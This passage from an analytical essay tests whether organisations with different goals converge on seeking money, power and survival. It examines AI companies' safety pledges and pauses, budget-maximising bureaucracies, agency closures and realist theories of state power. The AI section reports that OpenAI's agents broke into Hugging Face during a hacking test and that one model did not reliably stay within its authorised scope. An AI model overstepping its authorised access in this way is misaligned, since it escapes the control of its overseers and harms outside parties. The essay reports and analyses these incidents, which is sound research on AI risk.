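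Critics thought OpenAI was putting the means of pursuing its mission ahead of the mission itself. In the open letter *Not For Private Gain* (2025), former employees, legal scholars and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring, because it would remove legal safeguards that put the mission ahead of investors' returns. After talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the limit on investors' returns and made the business a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit received about a quarter of the shares and kept the right to appoint the board. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion,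 up from $852 billion in March.

OpenAI's documents describe convergence by reasoning very clearly. Its leaders started from an unusual goal and concluded that they needed what any ambitious technology company needs. But they wrote most of these explanations to justify changes they wanted to make, and employees and investors stood to become very rich from those changes. OpenAI's need for computing power explains why it sought so much money, but DiMaggio and Powell's theory better explains why it moved towards an ordinary corporate form to get that money, since investors were pressing it to do so.

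### Anthropic's pledge and the pauses of 2026

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with a particular concern for safety. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company argued that much safety research requires access to the most capable models, which gave it a reason to build them. Later that year, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safeguards.

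Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The news site Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. A critic could say that the promise was meant to hold under competitive pressure and failed once that pressure came, while the company's view is that keeping it would no longer have served its original purpose.

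On both readings, Anthropic was unwilling to lose its position at the frontier, and the reasoning resembles that in OpenAI's *Charter*. However, the two companies are not independent evidence of convergence, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, the companies compete for the same staff and customers, and each responds to what the other does.

Both companies also slowed some of their work in 2026. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).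 In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it was confident of additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of a model that, in internal tests, did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

These decisions count against the view that such companies will always put growth first, since lost weeks matter in a close race. But the decisions followed embarrassing incidents, and executives may have acted as much from fear of regulators, lawsuits or another break-in as from concern for safety. Most of the pauses were short or covered only part of the work, and OpenAI was looking for new investors at the same time.

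Rivalry probably explains some of the reluctance to stop for longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on how fast it moves, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the pace needed managing. If they meant it, both would accept slower progress provided their competitors slowed down too. Saying so requires little of them while no such agreement exists. A company that used a comfortable lead to pause would provide better evidence of willingness to slow down. Anthropic's new policy still leaves room for stopping only when it has such a lead.

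## Whether public agencies seek larger budgets and their own survival

A public agency has no shareholders to pay and usually no competitor that could bankrupt it, so most of a firm's reasons to grow do not apply to it. It gets most of its money from a sponsor, such as a legislature, which can also close it. Agencies have very different tasks, from inspecting mines to forecasting the weather. If officials in all of them seek more money and resist closure, that would support the pursuit claim, unless they do so for the same personal reasons.

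### Niskanen's model

The best-known theory of why agencies grow holds that officials try to get the largest budget they can. Niskanen sketched it in a short paper, *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), and developed it in a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971).

Niskanen listed things a senior official might want, including a good salary, perks, reputation, power, jobs to hand out, and an agency that is easy to run and easy to change. In the paper he claimed that a larger budget helps with all of these. In the book he made an exception for ease of running and changing the agency, since a large agency can be hard to manage. He expected the theory to fit even officials who care little about pay and want to improve public services, because improvements cost money. His argument is close to the usefulness claim, with the budget as the means. Managers who prefer larger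 firms have similar reasons, but shareholders can at least look at the firm's profit, and an agency's sponsor has no such figure.

Officials can act on this desire because the sponsor pays a lump sum for a year's work instead of buying it unit by unit, which lets them make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They also know what the work costs and roughly what the sponsor would pay for it, while the sponsor can't easily check the cost. In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the economist David Friedman explains that they would use this advantage to find the largest output that costs just less than it is worth to the legislature, and would exaggerate the cost of doing any less.

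Suppose an agency inspects bridges, starting with those most likely to fail, so each inspection is worth a little less than the one before. Q inspections are worth 100Q − Q² to the legislature and cost 60Q.

| Inspections (Q) | Benefit | Cost | Benefit minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 900 | 600 | 300 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 30 | 2,100 | 1,800 | 300 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
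| 50 | 2,500 | 3,000 | −500 |

The efficient number is 20, because after that another inspection costs more than it is worth. Officials who want the largest budget that covers their costs offer 40 inspections for 2,400. The legislature may accept if it thinks the only alternative is no inspections, which would leave it no better off. The agency then does twice the efficient amount of work, and the public gets no net benefit from having it. An auditor would still find no waste, because 40 inspections do cost 2,400.

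If an inspection cost only 40, the agency could cover the cost of up to 60. But the legislature gets no benefit from any inspection after the fiftieth, so officials would stop there and ask for 2,500. The work would cost only 2,000, leaving them 500 to use up. Niskanen thought officials in this position would have no reason to find out their lowest possible cost, let alone reveal it.

### What else officials might want

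Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger objected in *Toward a General Theory of Managerial Discretion* (1974) that officials who spend the whole budget on output have nothing left for other purposes. They proposed that officials want a discretionary surplus, the part of the budget above the minimum cost of the work. This surplus can pay for extra staff, travel or comfortable offices. In the bridge example, it is largest at 20 inspections, when the legislature would pay up to 1,600 for work that costs 1,200. Officials who cared only about the surplus would do these 20 inspections, the efficient amount, and keep 400 for themselves. Those who also wanted a large budget would choose between 20 and 40 inspections.

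Niskanen came to accept much of this. He restated his theory in terms of the surplus in 1975, and later called the general framework of his book clearly incomplete (Niskanen 1996). Focusing on the surplus also makes the theory more relevant to instrumental convergence, because an agency can use a surplus for many purposes, unlike money already committed to inspecting bridges.

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy doubted that senior officials gain much from a larger budget. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), he pointed out that everyone in an agency shares the benefits, while the people at the top do most of the work to win the money. A clerk in a pensions office may be promoted because of a new programme, but her director already has a secure job and may only have more meetings to attend. Much of the budget may also go straight to pensioners. Dunleavy thought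 senior officials would rather do interesting policy work in small offices close to ministers, and that they reshape their agencies to make this possible. When budgets are cut, they may protect the policy work and cut the routine work.

From 1988 the British government moved much routine work, such as paying benefits, into separate executive agencies, which left smaller departments to advise ministers. Margaret Thatcher's government wanted this change for its own reasons, so the reform is better evidence that senior officials would accept smaller departments than that they preferred them.

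In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the American political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agency heads often value autonomy more than money. They want a task that clearly belongs to them, with few rivals and few outsiders who can tell them how to do it, and they may refuse new work that threatens that autonomy. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI until his death in 1972, willingly accepted larger budgets for other work but resisted taking on drug enforcement. It would have brought more agents and money, but it would also have exposed the agents to bribes. The FBI did not get a major role in enforcing drug laws until 1982.

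### What the sponsor can do about it

Niskanen's result also depends on a sponsor that reveals how much it would pay. The political scientists Miller and Moe, in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983), considered a sponsor that conceals this. Suppose the legislature asks for a price per inspection and only then decides how many to buy. At a price of 60 it buys 20, and the budget is 1,200. At 70 it buys 15, and the budget falls to 1,050. Officials who want the largest budget now do best to quote the true cost of 60, and the agency does the efficient amount of work. But if the true cost were 40, they would get a larger budget by quoting 50.

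Legislators can also learn about an agency from other people. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that Congress can leave much of the monitoring to citizens and interest groups, who complain when an agency harms them. This probably exposes poor service better than excessive service, since people rarely complain that an agency does more than necessary, such as inspecting a bridge too often.

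Some legislators may want more spending than the officials do. In 2012 the US Army wanted to pause production of its main tank, but Congress paid for more tanks, partly to keep a factory in Ohio running. Niskanen had expected legislators who represent an agency's suppliers to favour large budgets. The Army didn't necessarily want a smaller budget, since it wanted the money for other things, but the example does mean that we can't infer what officials want from how much they receive.

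### Evidence from requests, pay and surveys

*The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collected reviews of the evidence from the two decades after Niskanen's book. There was fairly good support for the claim that officials usually ask for more money, but less for the idea that they personally gain from larger budgets. Robert Young found little connection between an agency's budget growth and its officials' careers. It was also doubtful whether officials have as much power over their sponsors as Niskanen assumed.

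*Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (Kiewiet, 1991), another chapter in the collection, cites a 1977 estimate that rising public demand explained only about half of the growth in government. Ambitious officials may explain some of the rest, but legislators with factories in their districts may too.

Agencies' budget requests are hard to interpret, because an official who expects the legislature to trim her request has reason to ask for more than she needs. How agencies spend money they already have may tell us more. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney (2017) studied purchases by US federal agencies, which generally lose any money they have not spent by the end of the financial year. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and the computer projects that agencies bought then were of lower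 quality. The Justice Department, which could carry over some unspent money for such projects, did not show the same pattern. So officials seem to rush because they would otherwise lose the money, rather than from a general love of spending.

Julie Dolan's *The budget-minimizing bureaucrat?* (2002) compared senior US officials' stated views on federal spending in 1996 and 1997 with those of the public. According to Government Executive (2002), the officials were keener than the public to increase spending on only two of 15 programmes, the environment and foreign aid. Career officials in the health department wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, although all three were part of the department's work.

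This is good evidence against the idea that officials always want more spending in their own field, but weaker evidence about their own agencies, because an official can think that the country spends enough on health and still fight for her office's share. The public may also favour more spending because it doesn't have to raise the money. Dolan's result is still fairly typical. *Altruism, accountability, and transparency* (Burke 2006), a study of American state budgets, concludes that most tests have found limited support for Niskanen's theory.

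Niskanen suggested that a government could pay the top 5 percent of an agency's staff less when the agency spends more on the same amount of work. This would help show why officials want large budgets. Those who wanted them mainly to raise their own salaries would have a reason to look for savings, while those who wanted power or money for their programmes might carry on as before.

### How often agencies close

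In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, Kaufman (1976) tested the common belief that government agencies almost never die. He found that 27 of the roughly 175 agencies that existed within US executive departments in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) studied 426 federal agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 251 no longer existed at the end of 1997. In *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) followed the 63 organisations created under the New Deal in Franklin Roosevelt's first term.

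| Study | Agencies | Followed until | Share that had ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaufman | About 175 that existed in 1923 | 1973 | 15% |
| Lewis | 426 created in 1946–1997 | 1997 | 59% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created in 1933–1936 | 2007 | 75% |

Much of the difference comes from which agencies the researchers included. Kaufman left out any agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973, so he missed those that failed young. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments, and these agencies may be less secure. Many of those he included did work that any government needs, and they had already survived for decades. New agencies seem much more likely to close. More than half of the New Deal organisations lasted no longer than 12 years, and about a third lasted at least 50.

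The researchers also disagreed about when an agency has ended. Kaufman counted an ending only when the boundary around a group of staff disappeared. Lewis also counted agencies that changed their name, location and functions, even if many of the staff stayed. When the National Archives moved into a larger agency in 1949 and took on new duties, Lewis treated the result as a new agency. Boin and colleagues did not, because it kept the same director, staff and building. Even under their stricter rule, which would make agencies look longer-lived than Lewis's would, three-quarters of the New Deal organisations ended.

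Public agencies are far from permanent, and they may not even last longer than firms. Glor (2013) compared death rates across published studies and found that the US federal government had the highest average, above that of private firms. The comparison is rough, though, because reorganising an office is very different from a shop going bankrupt, and both can count as deaths.

### Why some agencies last

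Lewis found that politics outside an agency strongly affects its survival, which suggests that survival does not depend mainly on how hard the agency's staff fight for it. An agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it began. The risk was roughly twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, perhaps because the agency's defenders then had less power to block its closure. Agencies that Congress had created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive order.

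Party politics explains less about the New Deal organisations. A Democratic president and Congress abolished 83 percent of those that ended, although Democrats had created them. Many dealt with an emergency, and the relief organisations lasted only about eight years on average. This suggests that governments do close agencies when the need passes, but they don't always do so promptly. The government set up the Federal Helium Reserve in the 1920s to supply its airships, and Congress did not vote to end it until the 1990s.

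An agency can also survive without anyone inside it trying very hard. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, start from the fact that closing an agency is costly and hard to undo. So a politician who is unsure whether an agency works may wait for more evidence before closing it. If many politicians reason this way, some useless agencies will last for years.

### The closures of 2025

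The second Trump administration severely tested agencies' ability to protect themselves. Its largest target was the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid. John F. Kennedy created USAID in 1961, and a 1998 law made it an independent agency. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had more than 10,000 staff and managed over $40 billion in the 2023 financial year.

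President Trump ordered a pause in foreign aid on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Within weeks officials had closed USAID's headquarters and put most of its staff on leave. In March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the government was cancelling 83 percent of USAID's programmes, and on 1 July the State Department took over what remained. Staff unions had sued. One federal judge found that the dismantling probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court let it continue.

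A large budget, decades of experience and a law that recognised its independence did not save the agency. This fits Lewis's finding about parties, since Democrats controlled the government in 1961 and Republicans did in 2025. But Republicans had also controlled it during Trump's first term, and Congress refused to make the deep cuts to foreign aid that he proposed then. The main change was in how far the president would go without Congress and how much Congress would tolerate. USAID also had few natural defenders among American voters, because most of the people it helped lived abroad.

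Other agencies had mixed results. The Department of Education cut its staff by nearly half, to about 2,200, although only Congress can abolish it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the central bank, which was meant to protect it from hostile legislators. In February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop nearly all work. Courts delayed his attempt to dismiss most of them, but in July Congress cut the maximum funding the bureau could receive by almost half. The legal protections gave the agency's defenders more time, but they have preserved little of its work, since staff are not allowed to do their jobs.

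The board of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private nonprofit that passed federal money to local stations, voted to dissolve it in January 2026, after Congress withdrew its funding in July 2025. The board could have kept an empty organisation going in the hope that a later Congress would restore the money, but the corporation's leaders said that dissolving it would protect public media better than leaving it open to further political attack. The corporation had already lost nearly everything, so it gave up much less by closing than Atlantic Philanthropies did.

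### Money, autonomy and continuation

Most officials seem to want more money for their agencies, at least when it comes without unwelcome duties. This looks mainly like convergence by reasoning, since a bridge inspector and a weather forecaster can each see what they would do with a larger budget. The rush to spend before the end of the year also fits this explanation, because officials appear to rush less when they can keep unspent money. But when officials stop asking for more, it is often unclear whether they have enough, which Dunleavy's theory allows, or know that the legislature would refuse, which is the only reason they stop in Niskanen's.

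More agencies may seek autonomy than money, since autonomy helps with almost any plan. But the evidence that they seek it consists largely of histories like Hoover's, and researchers have no measure of autonomy as simple as a budget.

Staff often fight closure, both to keep their jobs and to continue the agency's work, and the lawsuits over USAID could have served either purpose. Selection probably explains little of this resistance. It would favour a desire to survive only if agencies whose staff had that desire lasted longer, and politicians control much of what determines how long an agency lasts.

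## The realist argument that states must seek power

Nobody has the authority to close a state the way a legislature can close a public agency. States also differ more in their goals. Iran's rulers want to uphold Islamic law, Norway's government wants to pay for a generous welfare state, and the Kim family wants to go on ruling North Korea. If states with such different goals all seek power, that would be good evidence for instrumental convergence. Political scientists known as realists have argued for decades that great powers, at least, have little choice but to seek power. Realists write about states as single agents, as shorthand for the decisions of the people in charge.

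Older realists such as Hans Morgenthau traced the struggle for power to human nature. Structural realists, according to an Oxford University Press student guide to the theory, trace it to how the international system is arranged. The structural view matters more for the instrumental convergence thesis because it should apply to any agent in the same position, whatever its nature.

### Waltz on why different states behave alike

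Kenneth Waltz set out the structural argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). It begins with anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements. Anarchy in this sense can be orderly. A shopkeeper whose landlord breaks the lease can go to court, but a government whose neighbour breaks a treaty must rely on its own strength and whatever allies it can find, which Waltz called self-help.

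Waltz assumed that states want at least to survive. He did not think every government decision is about survival, and he allowed that some states might prefer to merge with others. He reasoned that a state must exist to achieve any goal other than its own disappearance. Bostrom gave much the same reason for self-preservation more than thirty years later.

Waltz expected competition and socialisation to make states more alike. Under competition, states copy whatever works for their rivals or fall behind. After Prussia defeated Austria and France, other powers copied its general staff. Through socialisation, a newcomer learns to follow the customs of the states it has to deal with. The Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917 expecting world revolution and scorning ordinary diplomacy. But by 1922 Lenin was telling his foreign minister to avoid big words at a conference in Genoa, and the minister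 made a deal with capitalist Germany.

Waltz's argument about competition resembles Alchian's account of firms and does not require leaders to be rational. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, stresses that Waltz deliberately rejected the assumption that states act rationally. But selection works only if unfit states fail fairly often, and few states disappear. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, argues that states can survive with many different policies. If so, Waltz's theory must rely mainly on imitation, and a government that copies a rival's army because that army wins is reasoning about means and ends.

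Waltz thought that states care first about keeping their position and tend to resist whichever state threatens to dominate the rest. He did not think they generally try to get as much power as possible.

### Mearsheimer's path from survival to hegemony

John Mearsheimer reached a stronger conclusion from similar premises in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He makes five assumptions:

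1. States live in anarchy.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack others.
3. No state can be certain what another intends, especially in the long run.
4. A state's first aim is to survive, with its territory and its control over its own politics intact.
5. States think strategically about how to survive.

Only the fourth says what states want, and none of them says that any state is aggressive. Mearsheimer derives aggression from them as follows.

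A state's neighbour has an army and might use it, so the state has reason to be afraid. If it is attacked, there is no international equivalent of the 911 emergency number to call, as Mearsheimer put it in a talk at the Wilson Center. Allies may help, but they have their own interests and could become enemies, so the state must look after itself. Being stronger than its rivals makes them less likely to attack and less likely to win if they do. A rational state that wants to survive therefore wants more power than its rivals have.

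Even if power is useful for survival, a state might decide that it has enough. Mearsheimer argues that it can't know how much is enough. Leaders may misjudge the present balance of power, and they have even less idea what it will be in twenty years, when a poor neighbour may have become rich. Only hegemony, meaning domination of all the other states in the system, would remove the doubt. He concludes that a great power should keep seeking power until it becomes a hegemon.

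In *A Calculus of Power*, Gowan connects this reasoning to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a man content with moderate power might still have to acquire more to protect what he had. Gowan concludes that there are no satisfied states in Mearsheimer's world.

Mearsheimer expects states to wait when the losses or risks of expansion would be too great, but to go on wanting more power. He also thinks that oceans make it practically impossible to conquer the whole world, so the best a state can hope for is to dominate its own region and keep any rival from dominating another. In his view, only the United States has managed this in modern times. His theory therefore allows for satiation, but at a level that almost no state reaches.

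This is a very strong form of the pursuit claim. Under Mearsheimer's assumptions, even a state that wants only to be left alone should try to dominate every state that might interfere with it.

### Expansion can make a state less safe

Defensive realists, including Waltz, accept much of this argument but reject its last step. The National Interest's *The Best Defense* describes Mearsheimer's offensive realists as maximisers and defensive realists as satisficers, who expect states to stop seeking power once they feel reasonably secure. Defensive realists need only show that, past some point, seeking more power makes a state less safe, even if leaders don't know exactly how much is enough.

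One reason is balancing, in which states arm or form alliances against a power that threatens them. Suppose a state has 30 units of military strength and four neighbours have 20 each. The neighbours distrust one another too much to form an alliance, and none would dare attack alone. The strong state then conquers one of them and gains its 20 units. It now has 50, but the other three are frightened enough to form an alliance with 60, so the state is in more danger than before despite its added power.

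Mearsheimer replies that alliances like this form slowly, because each threatened state would rather let another do the fighting. In the example, the strong state could conquer a second neighbour while the other two argue about who should help. Defensive realists also regard many past attempts at expansion as reckless, whereas Mearsheimer writes in *Security Studies* that he often sees strategic calculation in them, though some of the calculations turn out badly.

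A state can also make itself less safe without conquering anyone. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, analysed situations in which one state's efforts to become safer make others less safe. If a country that fears invasion buys tanks, its neighbour sees that they could cross the border and buys some too. Both countries end up poorer and no safer, although neither wanted a war. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, notes that the security dilemma gives a rational basis for hostility to build up between states that want only security.

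According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, and one country has 100 tanks, both countries are safe as long as its neighbour has between 34 and 299. But if an attacker can win with four-fifths of the defender's forces, perhaps because surprise is so valuable, the neighbour needs more than 125 tanks to be safe from 100. The first country then needs more than 156 to be safe from 125, and no pair of numbers makes both countries safe.

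The dilemma also depends on whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress can't be used to invade another country, but a tank can be used for either defense or invasion. Jervis combined the two conditions to describe four situations.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Others can't tell the difference** | The most dangerous case, because even a peaceful state has to arm as if it planned to attack | States alarm one another, but they can often all be safe |
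| **Others can tell the difference** | A peaceful state can show its intentions, but defending itself is expensive | The safest case, because a peaceful state can protect itself cheaply without alarming anyone |

Anarchy is the same in all four, so we can't predict from anarchy alone how hard states will compete. Glaser used this point in *Realists as Optimists* (1994) to argue that restraint is sometimes the best form of self-help. A state that gives up some offensive weapons can show its rival that it probably isn't planning an attack, which makes the rival less afraid and therefore less dangerous. Uncertainty about intentions, which Mearsheimer treats as a reason to seek power, is therefore also a reason to offer reassurance.

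This reply is weaker if leaders cannot tell whether attack or defense has the advantage. Many European generals believed before 1914 that attack did, but machine guns and trenches favored the defense. Many weapons can also be used for both. Jervis and Glaser may therefore be better at explaining what a well-informed state should do than at predicting what an actual government will do. But their argument still shows that Mearsheimer's conclusion does not follow from his five assumptions alone. It also requires that expansion make a state safer on balance, which depends on geography, weapons and how other states react.

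### Wendt and Schweller on what states want

In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), Alexander Wendt objected to an earlier step in the realist argument. He argued that anarchy does not determine whether states see one another as enemies, rivals or friends. States learn to see one another in these ways from how they have treated one another, and states with a different history could live under anarchy without competing for power. Wendt later pointed out that 500 British nuclear weapons worried the United States less than five North Korean ones would. Britain could do far more damage, and no world government restrains it, but Americans do not expect it to attack.

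Mearsheimer can answer that friendships end and that nobody knows who will govern Britain in thirty years. That is true, but it is not clear how much a state should do about it. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, argues that three of the five assumptions, including the one about uncertain intentions, are either untenable or too weak to support the conclusion, depending on their interpretation. For example, the assumption about intentions is correct if it means only that Portugal can't completely rule out a Spanish invasion, but this gives Portugal little reason to arm. The assumption is false if it means that Portugal has no idea what Spain will do.

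Wendt conceded that a single predatory state could force the others to rely on self-help, but the cause would then be what the predator wants, not anarchy. Randall Schweller, himself a realist, made this point central to his criticism of neorealism. In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), he argued that a world in which every state wants only security would be one of "all cops and no robbers", with little for anyone to fear. Realists who explain conflict by the search for security therefore tacitly assume that some states want more than security, such as land, revenge or prestige.

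In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Schweller (1994) had already argued that realists were neglecting such "revisionist" states, which want to change the existing order. States that want only safety should usually join the weaker side against a threatening power, but states that want gains may join the stronger side to get a share. For example, Italy declared war on France in June 1940, when Germany had nearly defeated the French. Mussolini hoped to gain territory, and France was by then too weak to threaten him.

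Mearsheimer's argument partly survives Schweller's objection, because it requires only that states can't rule out that another state is predatory. People likewise lock their doors on streets where nobody has ever been burgled. But they do so because burglars exist somewhere, and a lock doesn't threaten the neighbours, while an army may. If states only ever attacked out of fear, they would have much less reason to be afraid, and a rival could do a lot to calm them by making itself harmless.

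How strongly rivalry between states supports the instrumental convergence thesis therefore depends on what causes it. If states compete only for security, their rivalry is a good example of instrumental convergence. If the competition depends on a few governments that want land or glory for its own sake, it is mainly evidence about those governments' final goals.

### Why rational rivals could settle

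Two states that want the same territory still have a reason not to fight over it. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) begins by asking why wars keep happening despite the losses they cause. Both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to a division similar to the one a war would produce, because they would avoid the losses of fighting.

Suppose states A and B both want a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever wins. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than fighting. The width of this range, 0.2, is the two sides' total loss from fighting, so such a range exists whenever fighting causes losses and neither side enjoys it.

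This gives states a reason not to fight, but not a reason to stop seeking power. If A builds up its army until it would win with probability 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9, and A can demand a larger share without fighting. The build-up is worthwhile if it costs less than the extra share. If B responds by building up its own army until the odds return to 0.6, both have paid for weapons and the division is the same as before. So states could compete a great deal for power without ever going to war.

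Fearon considers three things that might stop rational states from reaching an agreement.

The first is private information. Suppose A has a secret missile and knows it would win with probability 0.9, so it will not accept less than 0.8. B still believes A's chance of winning is 0.6, so it will not concede more than 0.7. A could reveal the missile, but then B could prepare for it. If A merely claims to be stronger than it looks, B has little reason to believe it, because a weak state would make the same claim to get a better deal.

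Commitment problems arise when two sides can find a good agreement but can't trust each other to keep it. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1 in each of the next five years. War costs each side 0.1, and the winner keeps the prize for the rest of the period. A would win with probability 0.6 this year but 0.9 from next year onwards. B can expect 0.4 × 5 − 0.1 = 1.9 from fighting now, so an agreement that gives B 2 and A 3 over the five years would be better for both. But next year A could expect 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 = 3.5 from a war over the remaining four years, so it would not accept leaving B more than 0.5 of them. Even if B got the entire prize this year, it could count on no more than 1.5 in total, so it attacks now.

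Anarchy matters here because nobody can make A keep its word. The example also makes Mearsheimer's worry about the distant future precise, but it needs a large, rapid change in power, which most pairs of states usually do not face. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes a similar problem when striking first brings a large advantage, or when the disputed thing is itself a source of power. A country that gives up high ground such as the Golan Heights will be in a weaker position if its rival later asks for more.

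The third obstacle is a prize that the two sides can't divide, such as a throne or a holy city. Fearon doubted that this often causes wars, because one side can usually compensate the other with something else. Powell goes further and argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for agreement. A and B could draw lots, with a 60 percent chance that A wins. A could then expect 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war, and B 0.4 instead of 0.3. But the loser could go to war anyway, so this too is a commitment problem.

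*The Causes of War*, a set of UC San Diego lecture notes, gives the cost of peace as another reason for rational states to fight. In the first example, war would cost the two sides 0.2 in total. If they had to spend more than that on armies to deter each other, and a war would end the need for those armies, no division of the prize could make peace better than war for both sides.

### How Mearsheimer defends survival as the first aim

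Mearsheimer assumes that states want to survive and infers from this that they want power. His argument therefore can't show that agents would seek power whatever their goals, unless nearly all agents have reason to put survival first.

His main defence is the same as Waltz's. He illustrates it by quoting Stalin, who said during a war scare in 1927 that the Soviet Union had to exist before it could build socialism. This defence makes survival an instrumental goal, as Bostrom's thesis requires.

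Mearsheimer also appeals to history in *How States Think* (2023), written with Sebastian Rosato. In a passage quoted in The Misesian, they say there is "abundant evidence" that states have put survival above their other goals. They say the leaders of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, which broke up after the Cold War, wanted to keep their states together but couldn't.

That is doubtful for Czechoslovakia. Its president, Václav Havel, opposed the break-up, but the Czech and Slovak prime ministers negotiated it in 1992, and neither was facing an invasion. East Germany is an even clearer exception, since its freely elected parliament voted in 1990 to join West Germany. Many East Germans wanted freedom and a higher standard of living, and they could get both sooner without a separate state. They were much like shareholders who accept a good offer for their company. A state's survival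 is useful to its people only while the state serves their aims better than the alternative would.

These exceptions are rare, and governments usually resist being taken over. But Mearsheimer's argument depends on states putting survival strictly first, so that they would give up anything else for a slightly better chance of surviving. Such a state should keep seeking power as long as more power makes it any safer. A state that accepts a small risk in order to spend money on schools or pensions, as people accept a small risk of dying when they drive to work, can reasonably stop much sooner.

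## What states have done with their chances to gain power

Waltz expected states to arm or ally against any state that threatened to dominate them, which should make domination rare and short-lived. Mearsheimer expected great powers to take more power whenever the likely gains outweighed the risks. Both relied heavily on modern European history, so other regions and periods provide a fairer test of their theories.

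### How often other states stopped a rising power

In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) collected eight studies of state systems outside modern Europe, from Assyria and its neighbours after 900 BC to East Asia before 1900. They counted a state as balancing only if it was trying to check a potential hegemon by making alliances, strengthening its own forces or copying the leader's methods. They looked at the outcome separately, because states can try to balance and fail. Again and again, one state came to dominate. In China, for example, the kingdom of Qin had conquered all its main rivals by 221 BC.

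Their definition makes domination somewhat easier to find, because one state has to dominate only most of a system. Rome qualifies although it never subdued the Parthian Empire to its east. Eight systems are also a small sample. But Waltz claimed that hegemony leads to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate", and several long-lived empires are strong evidence against that.

Threatened states often left the fighting to others, as Mearsheimer would expect. They also had trouble telling which rival was the main danger. Around 200 BC several Greek states asked Rome for help against Macedon, which was closer and seemed more threatening. Within about sixty years Rome controlled Greece. Kaufman and colleagues add that a state may fail to copy a stronger rival because the necessary reforms would hurt powerful people at home. A conqueror can also bribe those people or set them against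 one another.

Waltz's prediction fits European history better. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), Levy and Thompson found that great powers regularly allied against land powers that came close to dominating the continent, though not against weaker leading land powers. Leading sea powers met much less resistance. Their *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) found that greater concentrations of power in the global maritime system led to fewer and smaller coalitions against the leader over the last five centuries. They attribute this to sea powers caring more about access to markets than about taking other great powers' land. So states seem to respond to what a powerful state wants as well as to how strong it is.

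Researchers disagree about what counts as balancing, even in European history. *Balancing, Stability, and War* argues that states did not balance against Napoleonic France until 1813, although it threatened them as much as the Soviet Union later did. This uses a strict definition of balancing, because Austria, Prussia and Russia had all fought Napoleon before then, though each also made a separate peace and took his side for a time.

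China did not return to lasting rivalry among equals after Qin's victory. A post from Oxford University Press (2019) describes the Chinese empire as dominating East Asia for millennia, though the empire broke apart several times. The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the balance of power and concluded, in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, that the evidence contradicts strong versions of the theory. A weaker version might fit the evidence if it claims only that states feel pressure to balance, not that they usually succeed.

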